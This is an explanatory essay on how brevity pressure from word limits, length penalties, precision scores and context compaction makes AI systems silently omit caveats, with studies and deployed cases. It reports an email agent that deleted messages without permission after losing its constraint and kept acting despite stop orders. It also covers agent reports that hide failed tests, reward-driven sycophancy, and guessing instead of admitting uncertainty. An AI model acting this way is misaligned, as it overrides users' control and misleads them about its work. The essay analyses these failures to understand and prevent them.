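# Concision pressure and the silent omission of caveats by AI systems

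## What counts as a caveat, a silent omission and concision pressure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of what people read in place of longer text, such as summaries of medical records, answers drawn from search results and reports on finished jobs. Short text costs less to produce and takes less time to read, so users ask for it, and the people who build and test these systems often reward it. Concision pressure is any instruction, score, reward or budget that favours less text, fewer claims or less context. The worry is that the words that limit a claim will be cut first, and that the reader won't be told.

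Take an invented passage about a new medicine:

> In a trial of 212 adults, the tablet lowered blood pressure by about 8 points on average. It may also reduce headaches in people who get them often. One of the three clinics in the trial found no effect. People with kidney disease need a blood test before taking the tablet, because it can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

Here are two summaries of it, each 28 words long:

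> A. In a trial of 212 adults, the tablet lowered blood pressure by about 8 points on average. People with kidney disease need a blood test before taking it.

> B. In a trial of 212 adults, the tablet lowered blood pressure by about 8 points on average, and may also reduce headaches in people who get them often.

Neither A nor B contains a false statement, but a reader with kidney disease who sees A will ask for a blood test, while one who sees only B may just take the tablet.

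The sentence about kidney disease is a caveat, which is a statement that limits how far a claim, recommendation or task should be taken. A caveat may be a condition, an exception, an uncertainty, a limitation or a piece of contrary evidence, such as the clinic that found no effect. A hedge is only a word or phrase that weakens a claim, like the "may" in the line on headaches. Summary B keeps the hedge but leaves out the caveat that this reader needed. This is a silent omission because nothing in B's wording shows that something is missing. If B had ended with "some people need a test first, see the leaflet", it would still have left things out, but the reader would have known to look for them.

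OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. If the assistant gives only the distance in kilometres, the answer counts as a violation even though the figure is right, because it hides the conflict between the two instructions. In the approved answer, the assistant uses six more words to say first that it can't answer in miles.

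People who grade summaries usually assess faithfulness and completeness separately. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and complete if it includes everything from the source that its purpose requires. (For a model's written reasoning, "faithfulness" instead means that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.) *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures faithfulness as the share of summary sentences with no factual error, and completeness as the share of "keyfacts", short statements of one important point each, that the summary covers. If the four sentences about the tablet are the keyfacts, A and B both score 100% for faithfulness and 50% for completeness, although only B could put a patient in hospital.

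A check of faithfulness alone has even less information for detecting an omission. The grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a model the source and one sentence of a summary, and asks whether the source supports every claim in that sentence. B passes this check. The general reason, according to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), is that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". A commission error, something added or altered that the source does not support, is visible in the output. This may be why all 50 benchmarks (standard tests) for misleading output surveyed in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) test for made-up content, but only 18% test for omission.

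A lost hedge resembles both kinds of error. Suppose a third summary states that the tablet reduces headaches. Its writer has only deleted a word, but the remaining claim is stronger than the source's, so it is a commission error and a grader can catch it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found "hardened uncertainty" in clinicians' notes too, where "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

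Grading schemes handle this differently. The rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) allows missing peripheral details but requires a claim to keep its original strength. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades citations in AI search answers on a five-level scale, because a choice between supported and unsupported misses claims that come from the source but have lost "a critical qualifier". Some lost hedges hardly matter, so a falling hedge count doesn't by itself show that a reader lost anything. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges and leave formal ones relatively more prominent.

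### What can go missing

- A scope limit, which marks where a claim stops holding. Experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) faulted an AI answer to a scholarly question for leaving out an exponential scaling problem, the limitation behind all the other computational concerns.
- A degree of uncertainty, like the radiologist's "possible".
- Contrary evidence, like the clinic that found no effect. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-Bench*, build test cases in which one view gets extensive supporting text and another, which the answer needs just as much, gets a single sentence.
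- A safety warning. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, OpenAI marks the bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation; the approved reply also covers when to see a doctor.
- A standing constraint, meaning an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, study a close relative, phrases like "do not include in the final report".
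- An admission of unfinished work: a test that never ran, a file that nobody opened.

### When leaving something out is a fault

Every summary leaves something out, and whether an omission is a fault depends on what the reader will do with the text. Summary A dropped the headaches, the clinic with no effect and the reason for the blood test. It is still a good summary for a patient with kidney disease, but a poor one for a researcher pooling trials, who needs to know about the clinic with no effect. Fox and colleagues concede that in medicine a concise note can legitimately leave out facts that came up in the consultation.

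*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines misleading news previews, each a headline with an image, by their effect on the reader. A model writes down what someone would conclude from the preview alone and then from the full article. The preview is misleading if the difference substantially changes what the event seems to be or imply. In the paper's example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public concern that aggressive operations are hitting ordinary immigrants.

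Writers often don't know what the reader will use the text for. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) separates this case from the one where the purpose is known by asking models to summarize each paragraph twice, once to answer a stated question and once for a reader whose questions "are not known yet". A caveat that seems unnecessary for the stated question may be the answer to a later one.

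Judgements about which facts matter can also be unreliable. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, but that test also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead base importance on past practice. They trained a program to predict which sentences of a patient's record clinicians put in their own summaries before AI tools were common. This is sensible, but the program will treat whatever clinicians habitually left out as unimportant. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one of the collections, 56% of all discrepancies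 were missing facts.

### Where the pressure comes in

Concision pressure can enter at four places: the instruction, the evaluation score, the training reward and the input budget.

The most obvious source of concision pressure is an instruction, as when a user asks for two sentences or a developer limits every answer to 100 words. Evaluation scores add pressure indirectly, because developers use them to choose between systems. A system that says less can score higher if a test subtracts points for length, or counts false statements but not omissions.

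The training reward changes the model itself. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then have it produce answers, score those answers with human ratings or another program, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The model tends to produce more of whatever the score favours, including things that nobody meant to encourage. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a ChatGPT model and got a more sycophantic model, one too ready to agree and flatter. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, the programs that do the scoring, gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. They add that this work did not look at rewriting, so it does not establish that training caused the hardened claims they found.

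The input budget takes effect before the model writes anything. A model can take in only so much text at once, and more text costs more to process, so engineers delete retrieved passages that seem unneeded (context pruning) or replace a long history with a short summary (context compaction). In an agent, a language model chooses a step, such as a search or an edit to a file, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The record of these steps soon grows too long to keep whole, so agents depend heavily on pruning and compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a study of side constraints lost during compaction, gave one of its six compressors an output of 500 tokens (word fragments) in experiments with histories of around 100,000. A caveat lost at this stage also stops guiding the agent's work, unlike one missing only from the final answer.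 Wang and colleagues observe that when agents pass summaries to each other, the receiving agent cannot see the transcript, so it cannot recover a rule that the summary left out.

### Poor selection and convenient omission

Under any of these pressures, a system can omit a caveat because it misjudged what to keep, as B did when it used eleven words on headaches, or because the text looks better without it. For example, an agent's report that leaves out the failed test reads like a report of success and may be scored as one.

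The same misleading text may have different causes. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, or it may be pursuing an aim that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. To support the last explanation, they want evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the reader as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose to mislead on that basis. Few studies of missing caveats collect such evidence. A reward can also favour flattering reports without any plan inside the model, so "the omission served the system's apparent success" is best read as a statement about effects. That statement is more plausible when reports consistently keep the good news and omit the bad, but choosing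 badly what to include can also produce this pattern.

### How a study can show that brevity is the cause

To show that shortness removes caveats from summaries, a study has to hold the source fixed, vary the length or the budget, and count the caveats that remain. Finding that short summaries lack caveats is not enough to show this.

A study by Wang and colleagues is close to a textbook example of concision pressure. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent hands work to another, each with a transcript that mixes useful facts with phrases limiting their use, either hedges such as "not confirmed" or restrictions on who may see what. Models then summarised the transcripts under caps of 40 and 25 words. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output, scored each phrase and each fact from 1 (preserved) to 0 (absent). For GPT-5-mini, the average score for limiting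 phrases fell from 0.919 under the 40-word cap to 0.690 under the 25-word cap, while the average for facts went from 0.990 to 0.997. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. The scores for facts rule out the possibility that the tighter cap cut everything equally. The study's baseline score of 0.954 is less useful for comparison because it pools five handoff formats, one of which told the model to keep the limiting phrases.

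Budgets don't affect every system equally. Man and colleagues had models shorten the same documents with half, all or double a default budget. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of cases in which all the required evidence survived rose by an average of 32.8 percentage points for the three strongest models and 3.9 for the three weakest. The weakest models were losing evidence for a reason other than the budget, probably because they failed to recognise that it was needed.

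*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) has the right design, because it summarises the same passage at increasing lengths, but it measures information loss by how many questions a model gets wrong when working from the summary. Man and colleagues object to that kind of measure because a model may answer correctly from prior knowledge even when the summary leaves out the evidence.

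Other comparisons change two things at once. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) compares a prompt with a 100-word cap to one with no cap that also asks for a different kind of summary, and acknowledges that the results isolate neither factor. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, one model's summaries supported more correct answers than another's but also used more of the allowed length, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of length.

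The last requirement is a condition with little or no pressure to be brief, because models alter caveats there too. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and differences in length did not fully explain the pattern. Wording also has an effect separate from length. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) examined whether expressed uncertainty survives when a model compresses its stored notes. Explicit labels helped on both models tested, but extra length helped on neither. A count of hedges lost under a word cap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many the same model loses when there is no cap.

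## Three cases from deployed systems

Such comparisons are rarely available for products in public use. The evidence from these products consists of one user's account of a lost instruction, a company's review of its own word limit, and counts of medical disclaimers in the output of models from several years.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works at Meta on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini at her home, access to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added the standing constraint "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting messages.

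Yue's screenshots show the agent announcing a "Nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Within about two minutes she sent three messages ordering it to stop, the last of them in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini to shut it down. Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at over 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion.

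Yue's explanation was that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction. That fits the timing, since the agent had followed the instruction on an inbox that was presumably too small to need compaction. But this is her own account, and Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the order not to delete anything without approval, and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence, because a model that has just read an angry complaint can produce such a confession from the complaint alone. The loss of the instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which arrived after the deletions had started. Perhaps the agent didn't read new messages until it had finished a run of commands, which would be a separate fault.

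The summary that replaced the agent's history would settle the question. Yue is right if the summary lacks the instruction. If the summary contains it, the agent broke a rule that was still in its context. *Lost in Context Compaction* studies this kind of loss under controlled conditions.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her saying she got overconfident after weeks of success on the toy inbox. A trial whose history stays too short to trigger compaction can't show what compaction will drop, no matter how long the trial runs.

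### A word limit in Claude Code

Weeks of testing also failed to catch a problem with a word limit that Anthropic added in April 2026 to Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a new model, Opus 4.7, was verbose, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Among other remedies, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a test). It also capped final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail", an exception that the 25-word limit lacked.

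Several weeks of initial testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

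This is better evidence of causation than Yue's case, because the engineers could compare the same model with and without the line. But Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, and it attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes". The line also contained both limits, so the result doesn't show which one caused the harm. The limit on text between tool calls is a plausible cause, since a model can use that text to work out its next step.

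A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* had a similar theory that when the model is told to be concise, it skips rereading its sources and leaves out the narration that would expose a mismatch. The user wrote a script to counter five such faults, and InfoQ treats the resulting improvement as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because the script changed five things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

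Anthropic measured coding quality. Coding evaluations usually run the finished program against a set of checks, so a final message that omitted "I haven't tested this on Windows" would score the same as one that included it. The 3% drop therefore shows a hidden harm of brevity but doesn't measure how many caveats were lost.

The complaints began in early March, so most of them had other causes. Anthropic also traced them to two earlier changes. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. The other is closer to what happened to Yue. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen" its course of action, and users noticed forgetfulness,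 repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

The third case concerns chatbots' warning that they are not doctors, which they used to give more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They took the questions from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. The images were divided equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Every model received each item three times. They used phrase matching and manual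 review to look for statements like "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but did not count advice to see a doctor.

For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% in 2022, 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety. For images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure appears inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and a simple average over the four models from 2025 is about 10%.

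Sharma and colleagues did not vary the length of the answers, so the decline is not in itself evidence of concision pressure. Product choices explain some of the pattern better. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its written answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%, a gap twice as large as the whole decline since 2022. For mammograms, the disclaimer rate of successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in May 2024 to 1.7% in August and zero by November. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot, which also points to changes made by the companies. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests a commercial motive, since people who see no warning worry less about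 false advice and use the product more.

Greater accuracy is another possible cause. Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, those that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). A developer might reasonably drop a warning as its model improves. But if newer models tend to be more accurate, anything else that reduced disclaimers over the same years would also produce a negative correlation.

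Newer studies report much higher figures, largely because they count more kinds of warning. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 queries from real patients to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, and under 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. One of the four models was xAI's Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. In this study, 89% of its answers told the patient to see a doctor, in some cases urgently.

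In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten chatbots on back pain and counted notices such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor". These notices appeared in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images, though the image test used just five cases.

Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a definition close to Sharma and colleagues', counting explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or diagnoses. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1–2% on chest X-rays for OpenAI's models of late 2024. The model version and the wording of the question probably matter a great deal. In *Curbside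 Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) described the same mental health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models gave the clinician a consultation-style response but gave the lay users simplified, hedged advice. A trend measured with one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

Reis and colleagues also measured answer length and found almost no correlation between word count and the strength of the warning (about −0.04). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the shortest answers, averaging 215 words against 785 for Grok 3, and gave urgent referrals most often. These results count against the idea that shorter answers generally carry weaker warnings. They don't test concision pressure, though, because nobody told the models to be brief, and 215 words leave plenty of room for a sentence about seeing a doctor.

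Readers may also lose little when a stock disclaimer disappears. "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether an answer is good or dangerous, whereas a particular patient would learn from the kidney disease caveat in the invented tablet example that they need a blood test. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers and asked whether they would seek a second opinion. The results for disclaimers were mixed, and the survey can't isolate their effect because the answers also differed in accuracy and tone.

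However, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers more often on high-risk images than on low-risk ones, so the disclaimers carried some information about risk. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo gave one for 34% of mammograms overall but 52% of those in the category most suspicious for cancer. Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful to most patients than a disclaimer, and the 97% that Reis and colleagues found suggests it was still standard in 2025.

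Readers can also miss a caveat that is in the text. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a 2026 Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner, found that the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results initially showed no disclaimer on health questions. Users saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and read to the end, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but replied that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". A phrase search of the full text would count such an answer as having a disclaimer, even though someone who read only the short version never saw it.

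### What such cases can and cannot show

If Yue's diagnosis is right, her case shows that an agent can lose a standing constraint in ordinary use and delete email as a result. Anthropic's case shows that a brevity instruction can lower the quality of work without the usual tests detecting it.

Neither shows how often this happens. Yue's is one session out of an unknown number. It came to light because messages were visibly disappearing and because a safety researcher losing control of an agent makes a good story. Fortune (2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views. When an agent loses a rule but happens not to break it, the user has nothing to report.

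The medical studies provide rates, but none of them changed how much the models were allowed to write, so they can't show whether brevity was the cause. Only Anthropic removed a brevity instruction and measured again, and it measured code.

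## How length and precision scores can reward leaving a caveat out

Anthropic withdrew its word limit because an evaluation score fell. A score that deducts points for length could have risen under the limit, even if the shorter answers left out a warning to users.

Length penalties address a real problem. Human graders and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit this. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model, which was then GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair of answers and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so a model tested against itself gets 50%. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible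 raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise but still include all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%.

### Taking length out of a win rate

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It uses a logistic regression, a formula that adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability:

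> P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the general strength of the tested model relative to the baseline. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical spread of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The term uses tanh, which levels off at large values, because going from 100 to 200 words should matter more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. In the last term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

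Dubois and colleagues estimated γ for each instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They then kept those values fixed and fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so that adding a model would not change the other models' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities across instructions. If the first and last terms add up to −0.4 for one instruction and the length term is +0.6, the formula gives a 55% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

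After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is decent evidence that the correction removed more bias than substance. It's weaker evidence that the corrected score gives caveats the right weight, because the researchers note that Arena voters may attend to surface features more than to factual accuracy.

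The regression does not measure what the extra text contains. If longer answers win partly because they include more warnings, φ captures some of that advantage, and setting the length term to zero removes it. A developer who adds a caveat to a model's answers will therefore raise the corrected win rate only if the judge's preference rises by more than the regression predicts from the added length. The predicted rise depends on φ, so it differs between models.

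The corrected score still doesn't reward terseness. Claude 2.1 scored 25.3% with its ordinary answers and 18.2% with concise ones, and of the six models tested, only Mixtral's score stayed about level. The concise answers may have lost useful content, or some length bias may have remained, and the test can't separate these explanations.

But a crude length correction can reward cutting. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most of the text is useless. A version of the correction without safeguards adjusted for the short length of the losing answers and raised the rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

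### A fixed price per character

OpenAI's HealthBench tests, which grade answers to health questions against rubrics (lists of criteria), use a simpler adjustment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), longer answers may contain valuable information but also have more chances to meet criteria, so a developer could raise scores just by making answers longer. The company also argues that needlessly long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians.

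On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Every further 500 characters cost 1.47 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate:

> adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a raw score of 68.2 and a mean length of 3,185 characters. The excess of 1,185 characters costs about 3.5 points, which leaves the reported 64.7. (These figures include a correction that OpenAI made on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covering newer models, followed in November.)

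The length penalty differs greatly between versions of the test. The last column below applies each rate to the sentence "People with kidney disease need a blood test before taking it", which is 62 characters long including the full stop.

| Test | Penalty per 500 extra characters | Astra's raw score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score | Cost of the 62-character caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
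| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 | 0.18 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 0.37 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 0.49 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.4 | 1,742 | 95.5 | 0.02 |

These penalties are small for one sentence, but the adjustment as a whole can change which model ranks first. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Terra beat Astra on raw score, 58.7 to 56.9, with answers about 500 characters longer. After the adjustment, Astra led 58.3 to 57.0. If the linear adjustment extends to zero length, an empty answer on HealthBench Hard would get a bonus of 15.7 points, nearly half of what Astra's answers scored before adjustment.

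OpenAI does not mention the penalty in the models' prompts, so it can't cause them to cut a warning during the test. The penalty would add pressure to leave caveats out if developers trained on the adjusted score or used it to choose between versions. The system card presents the adjustment only as a way of reporting results.

### When dropping a caveat raises the score

A length penalty of this kind gives a simple condition. Suppose a grader assigns an answer a quality score Q, and the final score subtracts λ for each token, so that an answer of L tokens gets Q − λL. Adding a caveat of ℓ tokens raises the penalty by λℓ. It also raises Q by whatever quality the grader credits to the caveat, which we can call q. The final score therefore changes by

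> q − λℓ

and the answer without the caveat scores higher whenever q is less than λℓ. The value of the caveat to the reader doesn't appear anywhere in this condition. It affects the score only to the extent that the grader's q reflects it.

Suppose a perfect answer scores 1, the length penalty is 0.0005 per token, and a caveat is 25 tokens long. The penalty for the caveat is 0.0125. If the grader adds 0.01 for including it, leaving it out improves the score by 0.0025. Suppose also that the caveat matters in 2% of cases, and that a reader who needs it and doesn't get it loses 5 on the same scale, because a serious injury outweighs the benefit of several perfect answers. Leaving it out then causes an average loss of 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 per answer, forty times the improvement in the score.

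Even a careful grader in this example will find the caveat useless 98 times out of 100 when picturing a typical reader. The grader judges one answer at a time, but leaving out the caveat harms a few readers whom the answer may never mention.

A writer can also save tokens by shortening the caveat. With the same credit of 0.01, any version shorter than 20 tokens scores higher than leaving the caveat out, so a good writer would keep a short version. A hedge such as "may" adds about one token, or 0.0005 in penalty, so a length penalty alone gives little reason to delete it. The caveats most likely to be dropped are those that take a full sentence to state and earn little credit from the grader.

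Unlike a per-word penalty, a hard word limit doesn't lower the score of a summary that stays within it, but a caveat takes up space that other content could use. Summaries A and B of the blood pressure tablet each had eleven words left after the main finding. A grader who gave more credit for B's line on headaches than for A's line on the blood test would prefer B, even with no penalty per word.

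How much graders deduct for missing content is hard to establish, but *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) gives one indication. It tested three small open models on 330 questions, with and without an instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. The instruction reduced tokens by 45.3%. An LLM judge's average rating fell only from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, while the share of answers it considered incomplete rose from 14.7% to 22.0%. Fewer answers broke off in mid-sentence, so missing content must account for the rise. The exact shares are unreliable, though, because the judge reported missing content too often and agreed poorly with a human reader about it (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

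The small drop in the average score also doesn't prove that the judge was lenient about omissions. If the whole drop came from the additional incomplete answers, each of those lost nearly 5 points. But a developer who compares average scores will see only the drop of 0.35, or 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting a 500-token answer by 45.3% would reduce the length penalty in the example by about 0.11, three times the drop in the rating, so the shorter answer would score higher overall.

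Such arithmetic shows which answers a score rewards, but not how a model trained on that score will behave. The model may never produce the highest-scoring answer during training, and other parts of the reward may favour caution. The same limit applies to calculations about precision and exam-style grading. Learning how models respond to such rewards requires training experiments.

### Scores that count only true claims

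A score can discourage caveats without measuring length. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, is a natural measure to use when trying to reduce made-up content. Suppose a model could make ten claims, eight of them 95% likely to be true and two 60% likely. If it states all ten, it can expect 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.60 = 8.8 to be true, an expected precision of 0.88. If it drops the two doubtful claims, expected precision rises to 0.95.

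Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, so removing a claim that is less likely to be true than the others are on average raises expected precision. An answer can therefore maximise its expected precision by making only one claim, the one most likely to be true.

Some caveats are doubtful claims of this kind. An early report that a drug interacts with a common painkiller may be only 60% likely to be correct, but a patient who takes both would want to know. Other caveats are nearly certain, such as the fact that one of the three clinics in the tablet trial found no effect, and stating that would raise precision. So would "individual results may vary". If that is 99% likely to count as true, adding it to the eight safe claims raises expected precision from 0.950 to 0.954. A precision score can therefore favour stock disclaimers over specific warnings that might be wrong.

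A hedge can also improve such a score if the grader checks the claim as worded, because "may reduce headaches" is easier to support than "reduces headaches". If the grader removes hedges before checking, they have no effect on the score.

Adding factual recall, the share of the relevant true claims that an answer includes, changes the result. Suppose the reader wants ten facts and every true claim in the example is one of them. With all ten claims, expected recall is 8.8/10, or 0.88. Without the two doubtful claims, it is 7.6/10, or 0.76. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Using expected precision and recall, F1 is 0.88 for the full answer and about 0.84 for the shortened one, so the model scores higher by keeping the doubtful claims.

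More generally, adding a claim raises this F1 score if the claim's chance of being both true and wanted is more than half the current F1. In the example that threshold is about 42%, and the doubtful claims are well above it. Under precision alone, they would have needed to exceed 95%.

But a recall term protects a caveat only if the list of wanted facts includes it. Suppose whoever wrote the list didn't think of the two doubtful claims and listed ten other facts, eight of which match the safe claims. Recall is then 0.76 whether or not the model states the doubtful claims, and dropping them raises F1 from about 0.82 to 0.84.

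### Grading answers as right or wrong

Precision scores favour leaving out a doubtful claim, whereas exam-style grading favours stating the claim and leaving out the doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

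The argument starts from a scoring rule that most benchmarks share, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes things up, while Model B always guesses when unsure. B scores higher, although most people would rather rely on A. Specific answers have a similar advantage over honest vague ones. If a question asks for a date, "September 30" might earn the point, but "Sometime in autumn" won't, even if it is true.

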